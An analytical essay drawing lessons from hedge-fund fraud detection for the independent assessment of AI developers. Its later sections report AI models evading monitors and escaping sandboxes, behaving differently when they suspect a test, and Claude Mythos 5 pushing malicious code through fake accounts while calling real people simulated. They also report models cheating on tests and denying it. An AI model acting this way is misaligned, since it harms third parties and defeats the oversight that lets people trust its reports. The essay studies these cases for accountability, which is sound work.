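About one flagged firm in 17 is fraudulent (2.9 out of 50). A flagged firm is nearly eight times as likely to be a fraud as an unflagged one, but it is still probably honest. If fraud were more common, a flagged firm would be more likely to be a fraud. If 50 of the 1,000 firms were fraudulent, the flagged group would contain 14 or 15 of them.

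An allocator can avoid all 50 flagged firms and still have 950 others to choose from. It gives up little by doing so, because Dimmock and Gerken found no sign that riskier firms compensated investors with better returns or lower fees. The allocator could instead investigate all 50, which would cost $625,000 at $12,500 a report. Either way, 7 of the 10 frauds remain among the firms that the model didn't flag, so the absence of a flag is weak reassurance.

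A hospital choosing an AI model has far fewer alternatives, and might have none left if it avoided every developer with a red flag. A regulator would need much better evidence than a one-in-17 chance before restricting a company's product.

### Possible red flags at AI developers

An assessor could watch for refused questions, late or missing test reports, departures or dismissals of safety staff, changes of assessor and broken commitments. The fund studies offer some evidence on roughly similar signs:

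| Sign at a developer | Evidence from funds | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused questions | About as common at funds with past legal trouble (15%) as at others (13%) | The answer would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker |
| Late or missing test reports | Amaranth's form was missing, but so were those of about 100 other managers | Testing took longer than planned |
| Departures or dismissals of safety staff | An average of 0.58 staff departures at funds with past legal trouble and 0.42 at others, a difference that could be chance | Better job offers, or a real breach of company rules |
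| Changes of assessor | 18% of funds with past legal trouble had recently switched a major data vendor, against 7% of others | The previous assessor was too busy or lacked a necessary skill |
| Broken commitments | Past violations helped to predict fraud | Circumstances changed after the company made the promise |

The figures for refusals, departures and vendors come from *Trust and Delegation* and concern trouble that had already happened. They are still a useful warning against relying on intuition. Staff turnover, which investigators commonly regard as a red flag, was not significantly higher at funds with past legal trouble. Switching vendors had one of the clearest links to such trouble, though it might seem a minor administrative matter. Brown and colleagues suggest that some vendors may have dropped a fund after finding inconsistencies in its data.

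An assessor who learns that a developer has changed testers should therefore ask the previous tester why. The tester may have been too busy, as OpenAI said METR was when GPT-5.5 came out, or it may have disagreed with the developer about access or results.

Counting departures can also make the wrong companies look good. A developer with no safety researchers can't lose any, while one with 300 will probably lose some every year. An assessor would at least need to know the size of the team, how many people normally leave and whether other teams lose staff at the same rate.

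### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret a single red flag. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information was involved.

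The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. The researchers said in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

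The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while giving an assessor information the assessor needed. OpenAI might then enforce the rule in good faith and still make other employees less willing to talk to assessors. Enforcing it only against people whose disclosures embarrassed the company would be much worse.

METR knows what Korbak told it, and OpenAI has the policies and the findings of its investigation. An assessor could ask to see the relevant rule, find out whether Korbak's managers had approved his contacts with METR, and compare his treatment with that of employees outside the safety teams who broke the same rule. A score that recorded only the dismissal of three safety researchers would be the same whichever side was right.

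A dispute about how a company's staff talked to METR could only arise at a company that had let METR in. The researchers' letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments the following month, although Apollo has since complained about limits on its access. The dismissals were therefore not a sign that OpenAI would abandon the programme altogether.

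### Too few companies to test a score

No one appears to have shown that any of these signs predicts later harm from an AI developer. The fund researchers could compare thousands of funds with lists of failures.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine AI developers. Suppose that three of them have a serious accident next year, and that a red flag had picked out exactly those three. There are 84 ways to choose three companies from nine, so a meaningless flag would match perfectly about 1.2 percent of the time. But a researcher who tried ten such flags, unrelated to one another, would have about an 11 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match. If only two of the three flagged companies were among the three that had accidents, a meaningless flag would match at least as well about 23 percent of the time.

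Most useful signs would be far from perfect. Dimmock and Gerken's model missed 71 percent of the frauds, and a sign of similar quality would be almost impossible to recognise as useful in a sample of nine companies.

The record of accidents is also short and uneven. Most publicly known serious incidents involving AI agents date from 2026, and much of the information comes from the developers. A company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't look, so good monitoring could be mistaken for a red flag. Companies with more users and more powerful models also have more opportunities for something to go wrong, which a fair comparison would have to account for.

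The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers' safety practices, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much they disclose, but there appears to be no published test of whether a low score on either predicts later harm. The scores may still be useful descriptions of what companies do, but without such a test, readers can't assume that a company with a better grade is less likely to have an accident.

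Researchers could start collecting evidence now by recording possible red flags before each major model release and deciding in advance which outcomes to count. Smaller outcomes would be more useful at first because they happen more often. Examples include a developer later having to correct its system card, or an outside tester finding a dangerous ability that the developer had said was absent. Several releases from one company aren't independent cases, but studying them would still provide more evidence than waiting for a few disasters.

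Red flags are only partly useful for evaluating AI developers. Scoring funds by their red flags works because there are many funds and other people record which ones fail. Neither is true yet of AI developers. Until both are, an assessor can use red flags to decide what to ask and whom, but has no sound basis for saying that a developer with three red flags is more dangerous than a developer with one.

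## Who pays the assessor, who sets the terms and who can walk away

Interviews, outside records, statistical tests and red flags are useful only if an assessor wants to find problems and can report them. That depends on who pays the assessor, who chooses them, and who controls what they can examine and publish. An assessor is independent to the extent that the firm being assessed doesn't decide these things.

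A firm that controls any of the terms of an assessment can get a favourable report without forging anything. If it pays the assessor, it can reward good news with more work, and if it chooses the assessor, it can pass over strict ones. If it controls access, it can show only its best records. If it controls publication, it can give the assessor full access and still keep the worst findings private. Independence in one respect doesn't make up for its absence in another. For example, an unpaid assessor who sees only selected files can report on them honestly and still mislead the public.

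### Three ways to vet a fund

| | Who pays | Who chooses | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder fund that vets a manager | Investors, but only while their money stays with the manager | Investors, though the manager can turn a feeder away | The manager | The feeder |
| Bayou's audit firm | Bayou | Bayou's finance chief | Bayou's finance chief | Bayou's finance chief |
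| Due diligence firm hired by an investor | The investor | The investor | The manager, who may lose the investment by refusing | The investor and the firm |

Feeder funds told investors that part of their fee paid for careful checks on managers. Fairfield Greenwich, the firm behind Madoff's largest feeder, eventually charged 1 percent of assets a year plus 20 percent of profits. On $7 billion earning 10 percent, those rates bring in about $210 million a year. A feeder that asked few questions could collect that income until the collapse, but would lose it if it discovered the fraud and withdrew. In a December 2005 telephone call, Madoff coached two Fairfield executives, who were supposed to be checking him for their investors, on how to answer the SEC's questions. Massachusetts regulators released the transcript in 2009.

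Bayou's founder, Samuel Israel, started the fund in 1996 and soon lost money. A genuine audit would have revealed the losses, so Bayou dropped its accountants, and its finance chief, Daniel Marino, set up a firm called Richmond-Fairfield Associates to sign the accounts. Investors received an audit opinion every year, but Marino was in effect hiring himself to audit accounts he had prepared. They put in about $450 million before the fraud came to light in 2005, and both men later went to prison.

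A firm that the investor hires has much less reason to please the manager. The investigators whose 444 reports Brown and colleagues studied worked this way, and could report a manager's lies to a client without the manager's permission. But independence doesn't guarantee hard work, so the investor still has to check that the assessor did what it promised. The Hennessee Group, an advisory firm that investors paid to vet hedge funds, recommended Bayou to its clients, and about 40 of them invested more than $56 million. In 2009 the SEC found that Hennessee had skipped two of the checks it advertised, including verifying Bayou's relationship with its auditor. Hennessee settled without admitting or denying the findings.

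### What an allocator can threaten

A manager answers awkward questions mainly because he wants the allocator's money. The allocator can refuse to invest until the manager cooperates, and a large pension fund can often get better terms than a small one. Refusing doesn't always change a manager's behaviour. Madoff turned down new money rather than allow managed accounts, but the allocators who refused to invest still protected themselves.

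A managed account gives the allocator more control than a promise of openness does. The manager trades only assets that the allocator owns, and he can't invent holdings because the allocator chooses the custodian and the administrator. If the allocator stops trusting him, it can cancel his authority to trade the same day and still own the assets, though selling the illiquid ones may take months.

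Managed accounts are expensive to run and show the allocator every position, so many managers accept them only for large sums. A manager might also favour other clients by putting his best trades in his main fund and the rest in the managed account, and the allocator would have to compare the two sets of returns to notice. In 2009 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, asked its hedge fund managers for managed accounts and other changes in terms. Few investors are large enough that such a demand would be likely to succeed.

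An allocator that has already invested in an ordinary fund can threaten to withdraw. The fund's contract may limit this threat by requiring months of notice or capping quarterly withdrawals, and during the 2008 crisis many funds suspended withdrawals. Withdrawals also test whether the money exists. Late in 2008, Madoff's clients asked to withdraw about $7 billion that he didn't have, and he confessed soon afterwards.

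Law can give investors information and protections they would otherwise have to bargain for. In August 2023, the SEC adopted rules that would have required advisers to private funds to send investors quarterly statements of fees and performance, and registered advisers to have every fund audited once a year. The rules would also have restricted secret deals that gave favoured investors better information or easier withdrawals. Fund industry groups sued, and in June 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down all of the rules. It held that one provision the SEC relied on covered only retail customers, and that the SEC could not rely on another because it had not connected the rules closely enough to fraud.

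The ruling left the custody rule in place, but a pension fund that wants quarterly fee statements has to negotiate for them. That may be tolerable for investors who can hire lawyers and put their money elsewhere, but the people an AI model might harm usually have no contract with its developer to negotiate.

### METR's report on four developers

METR has gone further than most assessors in avoiding payment from the companies it assesses. It says it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and that it won't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a METR publication, adds that METR takes no compensation for risk assessments. But METR accepts large amounts of free model use from developers, which would be costly to replace.

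Access is a harder problem than money. METR lists 15 model evaluations since 2023 and did only three without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models whose weights anyone could download. METR needs permission to study a closed model before release, or one that a company uses only internally. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

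METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to block it.

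In the report, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. According to METR's summary, the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

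Some of the evidence came from a METR researcher who had spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, much as they can read a model's written reasoning. An outsider with only a customer's account could not have established either point.

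Under the agreements, any company could also withdraw without an announcement until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. METR prepared the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently read its own assessment and then withdraw.

Suppose ten companies join an exercise like this and four receive alarming private reports. If three of those four withdraw and the other seven companies stay, only one company in the public report will have alarming results. Readers would see a rate of one in seven when the true rate was four in ten, and they couldn't correct for this because they wouldn't know that ten had joined. Hedge fund databases have the same bias when they leave out failed funds, but researchers can look for a closed fund in old copies of a database. A company that withdraws from an assessment before anyone announces its participation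 may leave no public trace.

METR has not said that any company left, the four it named include some of the largest developers, and the published findings were not flattering. But an exit option can affect a report even if nobody uses it, because an assessor who pushes too hard over a redaction may lose the company's participation altogether. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced both the exit option and how strongly it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

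METR stood by its conclusions and called the exercise an excellent step forward. Without the exit option, some companies might have refused to join, and the public would have learned less. METR could remove most of the bias with a small change, announcing the participants at the start and later naming any that left, with or without giving a reason. A company that found this unacceptable could decline before it knew its results.

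### The pledge of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone can't reveal those risks.

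In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access to its internal AI tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. According to NPR, METR's published findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development worried people in the field in November and prompted calls for regulation.

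Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison of METR with bank supervisors because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

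The criticism of METR's authority is right, and good conduct by either side would not answer it. The social ties are harder to judge. In a small field, the people who understand these systems often know one another, and some have worked for both assessors and developers. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. Disclosure and waiting periods between jobs can reduce the problem, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments have a section on both.

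### The pilots inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published an unusually full account of its terms. Its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the tests.

| | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
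| Payment | No fee. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| Staff | OpenAI approves each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Access | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with their raw reasoning; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety documents |
| More access | Transluce can ask, OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports the requests and answers publicly |
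| Redaction | OpenAI sees the report first and can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Internal-only models | Transluce can't publish results about them |
| Disputes | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce keeps editorial control and can say if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The committee will receive the complete findings. That access is a protection if the committee is willing to challenge the company's managers, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

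The restriction on internal-only models could hide the most important results. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. Transluce could report a serious problem with such a model to the committee but not to the public. OpenAI also decides which models to release, so a result might stay private because it was bad enough to persuade the company not to release the model.

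The other pilots have different terms. OpenAI chose which training run METR would study, OpenAI's largest so far of one important kind, but METR sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo will write two public reports. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". How Apollo can use what employees tell it also depends on the attestation rule.

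Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, since it will study the models' inner workings mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's reported recent interest in buying it makes their relationship unusual for an assessor and the company it assesses.

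Redactions do more damage in AI than in accounting. Readers of a fund's audited accounts never see the auditor's notes, but they can rely on published standards for what the auditor's opinion means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Without them, a reader who can't see the evidence learns little from a favourable verdict. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks that it is premature to talk of "auditing" and that the evidence should be public.

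### Less than Altman promised

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo also said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, said online that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

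Korbak's distinction matters when an assessor finds something unexpected. Suppose Apollo is studying one training run and sees signs that a problem began in an earlier one. An employee could probably open the earlier records or ask a colleague. Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for them, and OpenAI could refuse. A company may well agree, as OpenAI did when it supplied more transcripts for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which greatly improved the inquiry. But the assessor can't count on this, especially when the records are damaging.

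OpenAI has reasons for moving slowly. It told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal in computer security, because attackers also read the reports. Checking the backgrounds of people who will handle valuable secrets is reasonable too.

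The assessors justify taking part by arguing that a limited inspection is better than none if its limits are disclosed. Transluce described its pilot as a first step and said that it and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research treated the right to publicly explain its working conditions as essential to the agreement.

Apollo used that right within three weeks, when it complained that OpenAI had narrowed its assignment. Nightingale, the safety research group that had criticised the pilots in November, wrote that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo had set out to test. Faisal reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" during continuing talks. Apollo probably was trying to influence the decision. An allocator in the same position could keep its money,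 but an unpaid assessor has little to bargain with except publicity.

Altman has not yet kept his promise, since the assessors say they don't have such access. The pilots may still produce useful findings about particular models, but those findings would not amount to a verdict on OpenAI as a whole.

### Who could refuse on the public's behalf

A hedge fund that loses its auditor may also lose investors and face questions from the SEC, but OpenAI can go on training and selling models if an assessor resigns in protest. AI assessors therefore need someone else to act on their reports.

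Large customers are the closest match to an allocator. A bank or a hospital chain can refuse to buy a model until the developer shows it an outside assessment, and can write that condition into the contract. But it mainly cares whether the model works well for its own staff and the people it serves, so it has little reason to pay for tests of whether a stranger could use the same model to design a weapon.

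Insurers have sometimes acted as inspectors. In the nineteenth century, Hartford Steam Boiler inspected the boilers it insured because every explosion cost it money. An AI insurer could likewise demand an assessment and charge more if the results were bad. But its financial interest in preventing damage ends at the policy limit. If a developer has $200 million of cover and its model causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer pays 2 percent of the loss. Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude damage involving generative AI.

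A developer's shareholders have money at stake, as allocators do, but they also profit from a quick launch and can't lose more than they invested. A launch might have a 99 percent chance of earning $5 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and bankrupting the company. Shareholders with $100 billion invested would expect to gain about $5 billion and lose about $1 billion, so they would favour the launch. It would still be a terrible idea, because the expected damage to everyone is $10 billion, about twice the expected earnings.

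Governments can refuse a model on behalf of people who have no contract with the developer. They can make outside assessment a condition of selling a model and can demand records by law. They also buy a great deal of software, so as customers they could set such conditions before any new law passed.

### What the law requires of developers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside assessment. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. The main exceptions are for models as safe as one the company has already shown to be acceptable, and for cases where the company looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

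The company still chooses the evaluators under the code. The European Commission has stronger powers under the act itself. It can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and demand access, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble those the SEC had over Madoff, and their value will depend on whether officials use them.

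California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must say how much outsiders were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar disclosures and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside assessor.

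In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went much further, proposing that Congress make risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators compulsory for frontier developers and let the government block training that is too risky. He also suggested that a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor. Under such a law, a developer couldn't end an inspection because it disliked the results, which would answer Gyges's main objection.

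Compulsory assessment can still fail if the developer picks and pays the assessor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), using factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private pollution auditors. Under the usual system, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, payment or rechecking mattered most.

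In a similar system for AI, every large developer could pay a fee and a public body could assign the assessors. This would be harder to run than the Gujarat system, because only a few organisations can assess frontier models and a random draw might pick an assessor without the necessary skill. The public body could instead rotate qualified teams and have a second team repeat part of each assessment.

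AI assessors do not yet have an allocator's leverage, and of the conditions that the fund methods depend on, this is the one they meet least often. METR and Transluce have shown that assessors can avoid taking fees from developers, but developers still decide which assessors get access, what they see and how long they stay. An allocator can protect its money by leaving a suspicious fund, whereas the public remains exposed to a dangerous model whether or not the assessor stays.

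## When the firm is honest but the model may not be

Madoff knew his reported returns were false, but an AI developer may believe a false safety claim that it publishes. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some relevant transcripts, and that staff found a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

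That mistake concerned events that had already happened and left records. A claim about how a model will behave next month is harder to get right, especially if the model behaves differently when tested. The closest parallel in finance is the rogue trader, who deceives the bank he works for.

### Two traders who deceived their own banks

Nick Leeson ran futures trading in Singapore for Barings, a British bank, and also ran the office that recorded and settled the trades. From 1992 he hid losses in an error account, number 88888, which he kept out of most reports to London. His managers thought he was making large profits, but by the end of 1994 the account had lost £208 million. He bet even more heavily on Japanese shares after the Kobe earthquake in January 1995, and the bank collapsed the next month with losses of £827 million.

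Barings' internal auditors warned in August 1994 that Leeson had too much power and recommended that he give up the record-keeping, but he kept doing both the trading and the record-keeping. The London office also sent the Singapore office hundreds of millions of pounds to cover his trades without matching the payments to customers' positions. The Singapore exchange had its own record of the account, and in January 1995 it wrote to Barings' Singapore office about a shortfall of more than $100 million in that account.

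Société Générale, a French bank, had separated trading from record-keeping, but Jérôme Kerviel, one of its traders, had once worked in the department that processed trades and knew how it operated. By January 2008 he had about €50 billion in unauthorised bets on share indexes, more than the whole bank was worth, and he had entered fictitious trades to make the risk look small. Control staff questioned him many times but usually accepted his explanations. An internal inquiry later counted more than 70 alerts. The fraud ended when staff checked with a bank he had named as the other party to some trades, and that bank did not recognise them. Société Générale lost €4.9 billion.

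The Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated Barings for the British government, called for a clear separation of trading from settlement and record-keeping. Reviews of the Société Générale case recommended confirming trades directly with counterparties and requiring traders to take two consecutive weeks of leave. Kerviel had taken four days off in 2007. Leave can expose a hidden position because the position needs constant attention, and a colleague covering the desk will receive the awkward questions about it.

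A French appeal court cut the damages Kerviel owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss. A developer whose model misleads it could also be partly at fault.

### Applying the banks' remedies to a model

The easiest remedy to copy from investment funds is keeping records where the trader can't change them. In the incident METR investigated in August, a log the agents couldn't access would have kept them from altering transcripts. But a model still writes the reasoning that goes into the log, so auditors who read it are relying partly on the model's own account, as they would be with records written by a trader.

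Separate records also need a reader who understands them, as Société Générale found. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has been measuring how well automated monitors do this job. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties monitors depend on were weakening. In one experiment, researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the results for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure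 excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

Enforced leave has only a weak counterpart for AI models. A developer can interrupt an agent during a long task and give the work to a different model, which might detect something odd. A fresh copy of the same model would be a poor substitute because it would likely share the original's tendencies. Leave also exposes frauds that need upkeep. A model that acts differently when a task looks like a test needs no such upkeep, so taking it off the task wouldn't expose the behavior in this way.

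Reconciliation with counterparties works when a model affects computers outside the developer's control, as in the Hugging Face case. In July 2026, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during one of AISI's tests. Scientific American reported that AISI noticed because its general monitoring detected unusual network traffic. The traffic record was independent of the model's account, as the Singapore exchange's figures were of Leeson's.

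Reconciliation can only catch something that has already happened. Leeson had already lost the money, and anyone who compared the right two sets of books could have found the losses. A model's tendency to behave badly outside tests leaves no record until the model acts on it. To detect it earlier, an assessor has to put the model in a realistic situation and hope that it behaves as it would in a real one.

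### When the model suspects a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. In one of AISI's tests, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent of cases. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, says that some of the properties it tracks are weakening faster than expected.

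Anthropic had found something similar. In November, Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but said that these suspicions made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

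A model can consider that it is in a test and still act as it would have otherwise. Anthropic therefore also looked for signs that awareness affected a decision. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers need the size of the effect to know how far to discount the test results.

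The discount could be large. Suppose an assessor runs a scenario 1,000 times and sees no bad behaviour. If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3 percent. But if the model suspects a test in 96 percent of the runs, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 runs are informative. With 40 clean runs, the model could still behave badly in up to about 7 percent of the situations it takes to be real, at the same confidence level. Even that limit assumes that the assessor can always tell when the model suspects a test and that the 40 runs resemble ordinary use.

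After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate of misbehavior could be zero. But a model that behaves well only when observed would produce the same result, so the runs do little to distinguish it from one that behaves well everywhere. An inspection announced in advance has the same weakness, which is why the SEC's examinations of advisers' custody of client assets are unannounced.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may behave unusually well if it believes its conduct is being graded, but if it believes the people and computers around it are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real ones. An assessor needs to know which the model suspects. Because Mythos 5.2's results were clean, the worry is that it suspected its conduct was being graded.

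The second belief is dangerous in itself if it is false. In the four incidents that Anthropic reported, its models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal use. If that rate applied to each task, a company's agents carrying out 100,000 tasks a day might dismiss real consequences as imaginary in 760 of them.

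### What the model said and what it did

The model in AISI's July incident was Claude Mythos 5. AISI had given it a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations.

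In the worst run, the model failed to get in by permitted means and then submitted malicious code to a software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. The model created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model continued even after another developer warned that the code was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

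During the attack, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if AISI had invented them. This might have been an honest mistake, in which case better information should have stopped the model. AISI tested this by replaying the incident in October, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, removed its misleading language, and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, while another AI system simulated the outside world so that nobody could be hurt.

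In separate runs, the researchers stopped the task and asked the model about the maintainer. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16 clarifications in place, it still continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs.

An allocator who caught a manager doing this would call him a liar, since the manager had just shown that he knew the rule. A model's behaviour has another possible explanation. Its training may have taught it to answer direct questions about harm correctly without having the same effect on how it acts during a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test it.

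The answers also depended on what the researchers asked and when. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, what the models said clearly differed from what they did in just three of the six, including Mythos 5. The researchers also repeated a question after each step of 25 runs. As its attack progressed, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this.

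Some of the model's arguments were weak. It often concluded that the project's maintainer was a machine because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although the year was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was completing the task.

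A model can also deny what it has done when questioned. AISI tested five advanced models for cheating on hacking tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Because a model may state a rule correctly and then break it, or break a rule and then deny it, an assessor should give far more weight to what the model does than to what it says.

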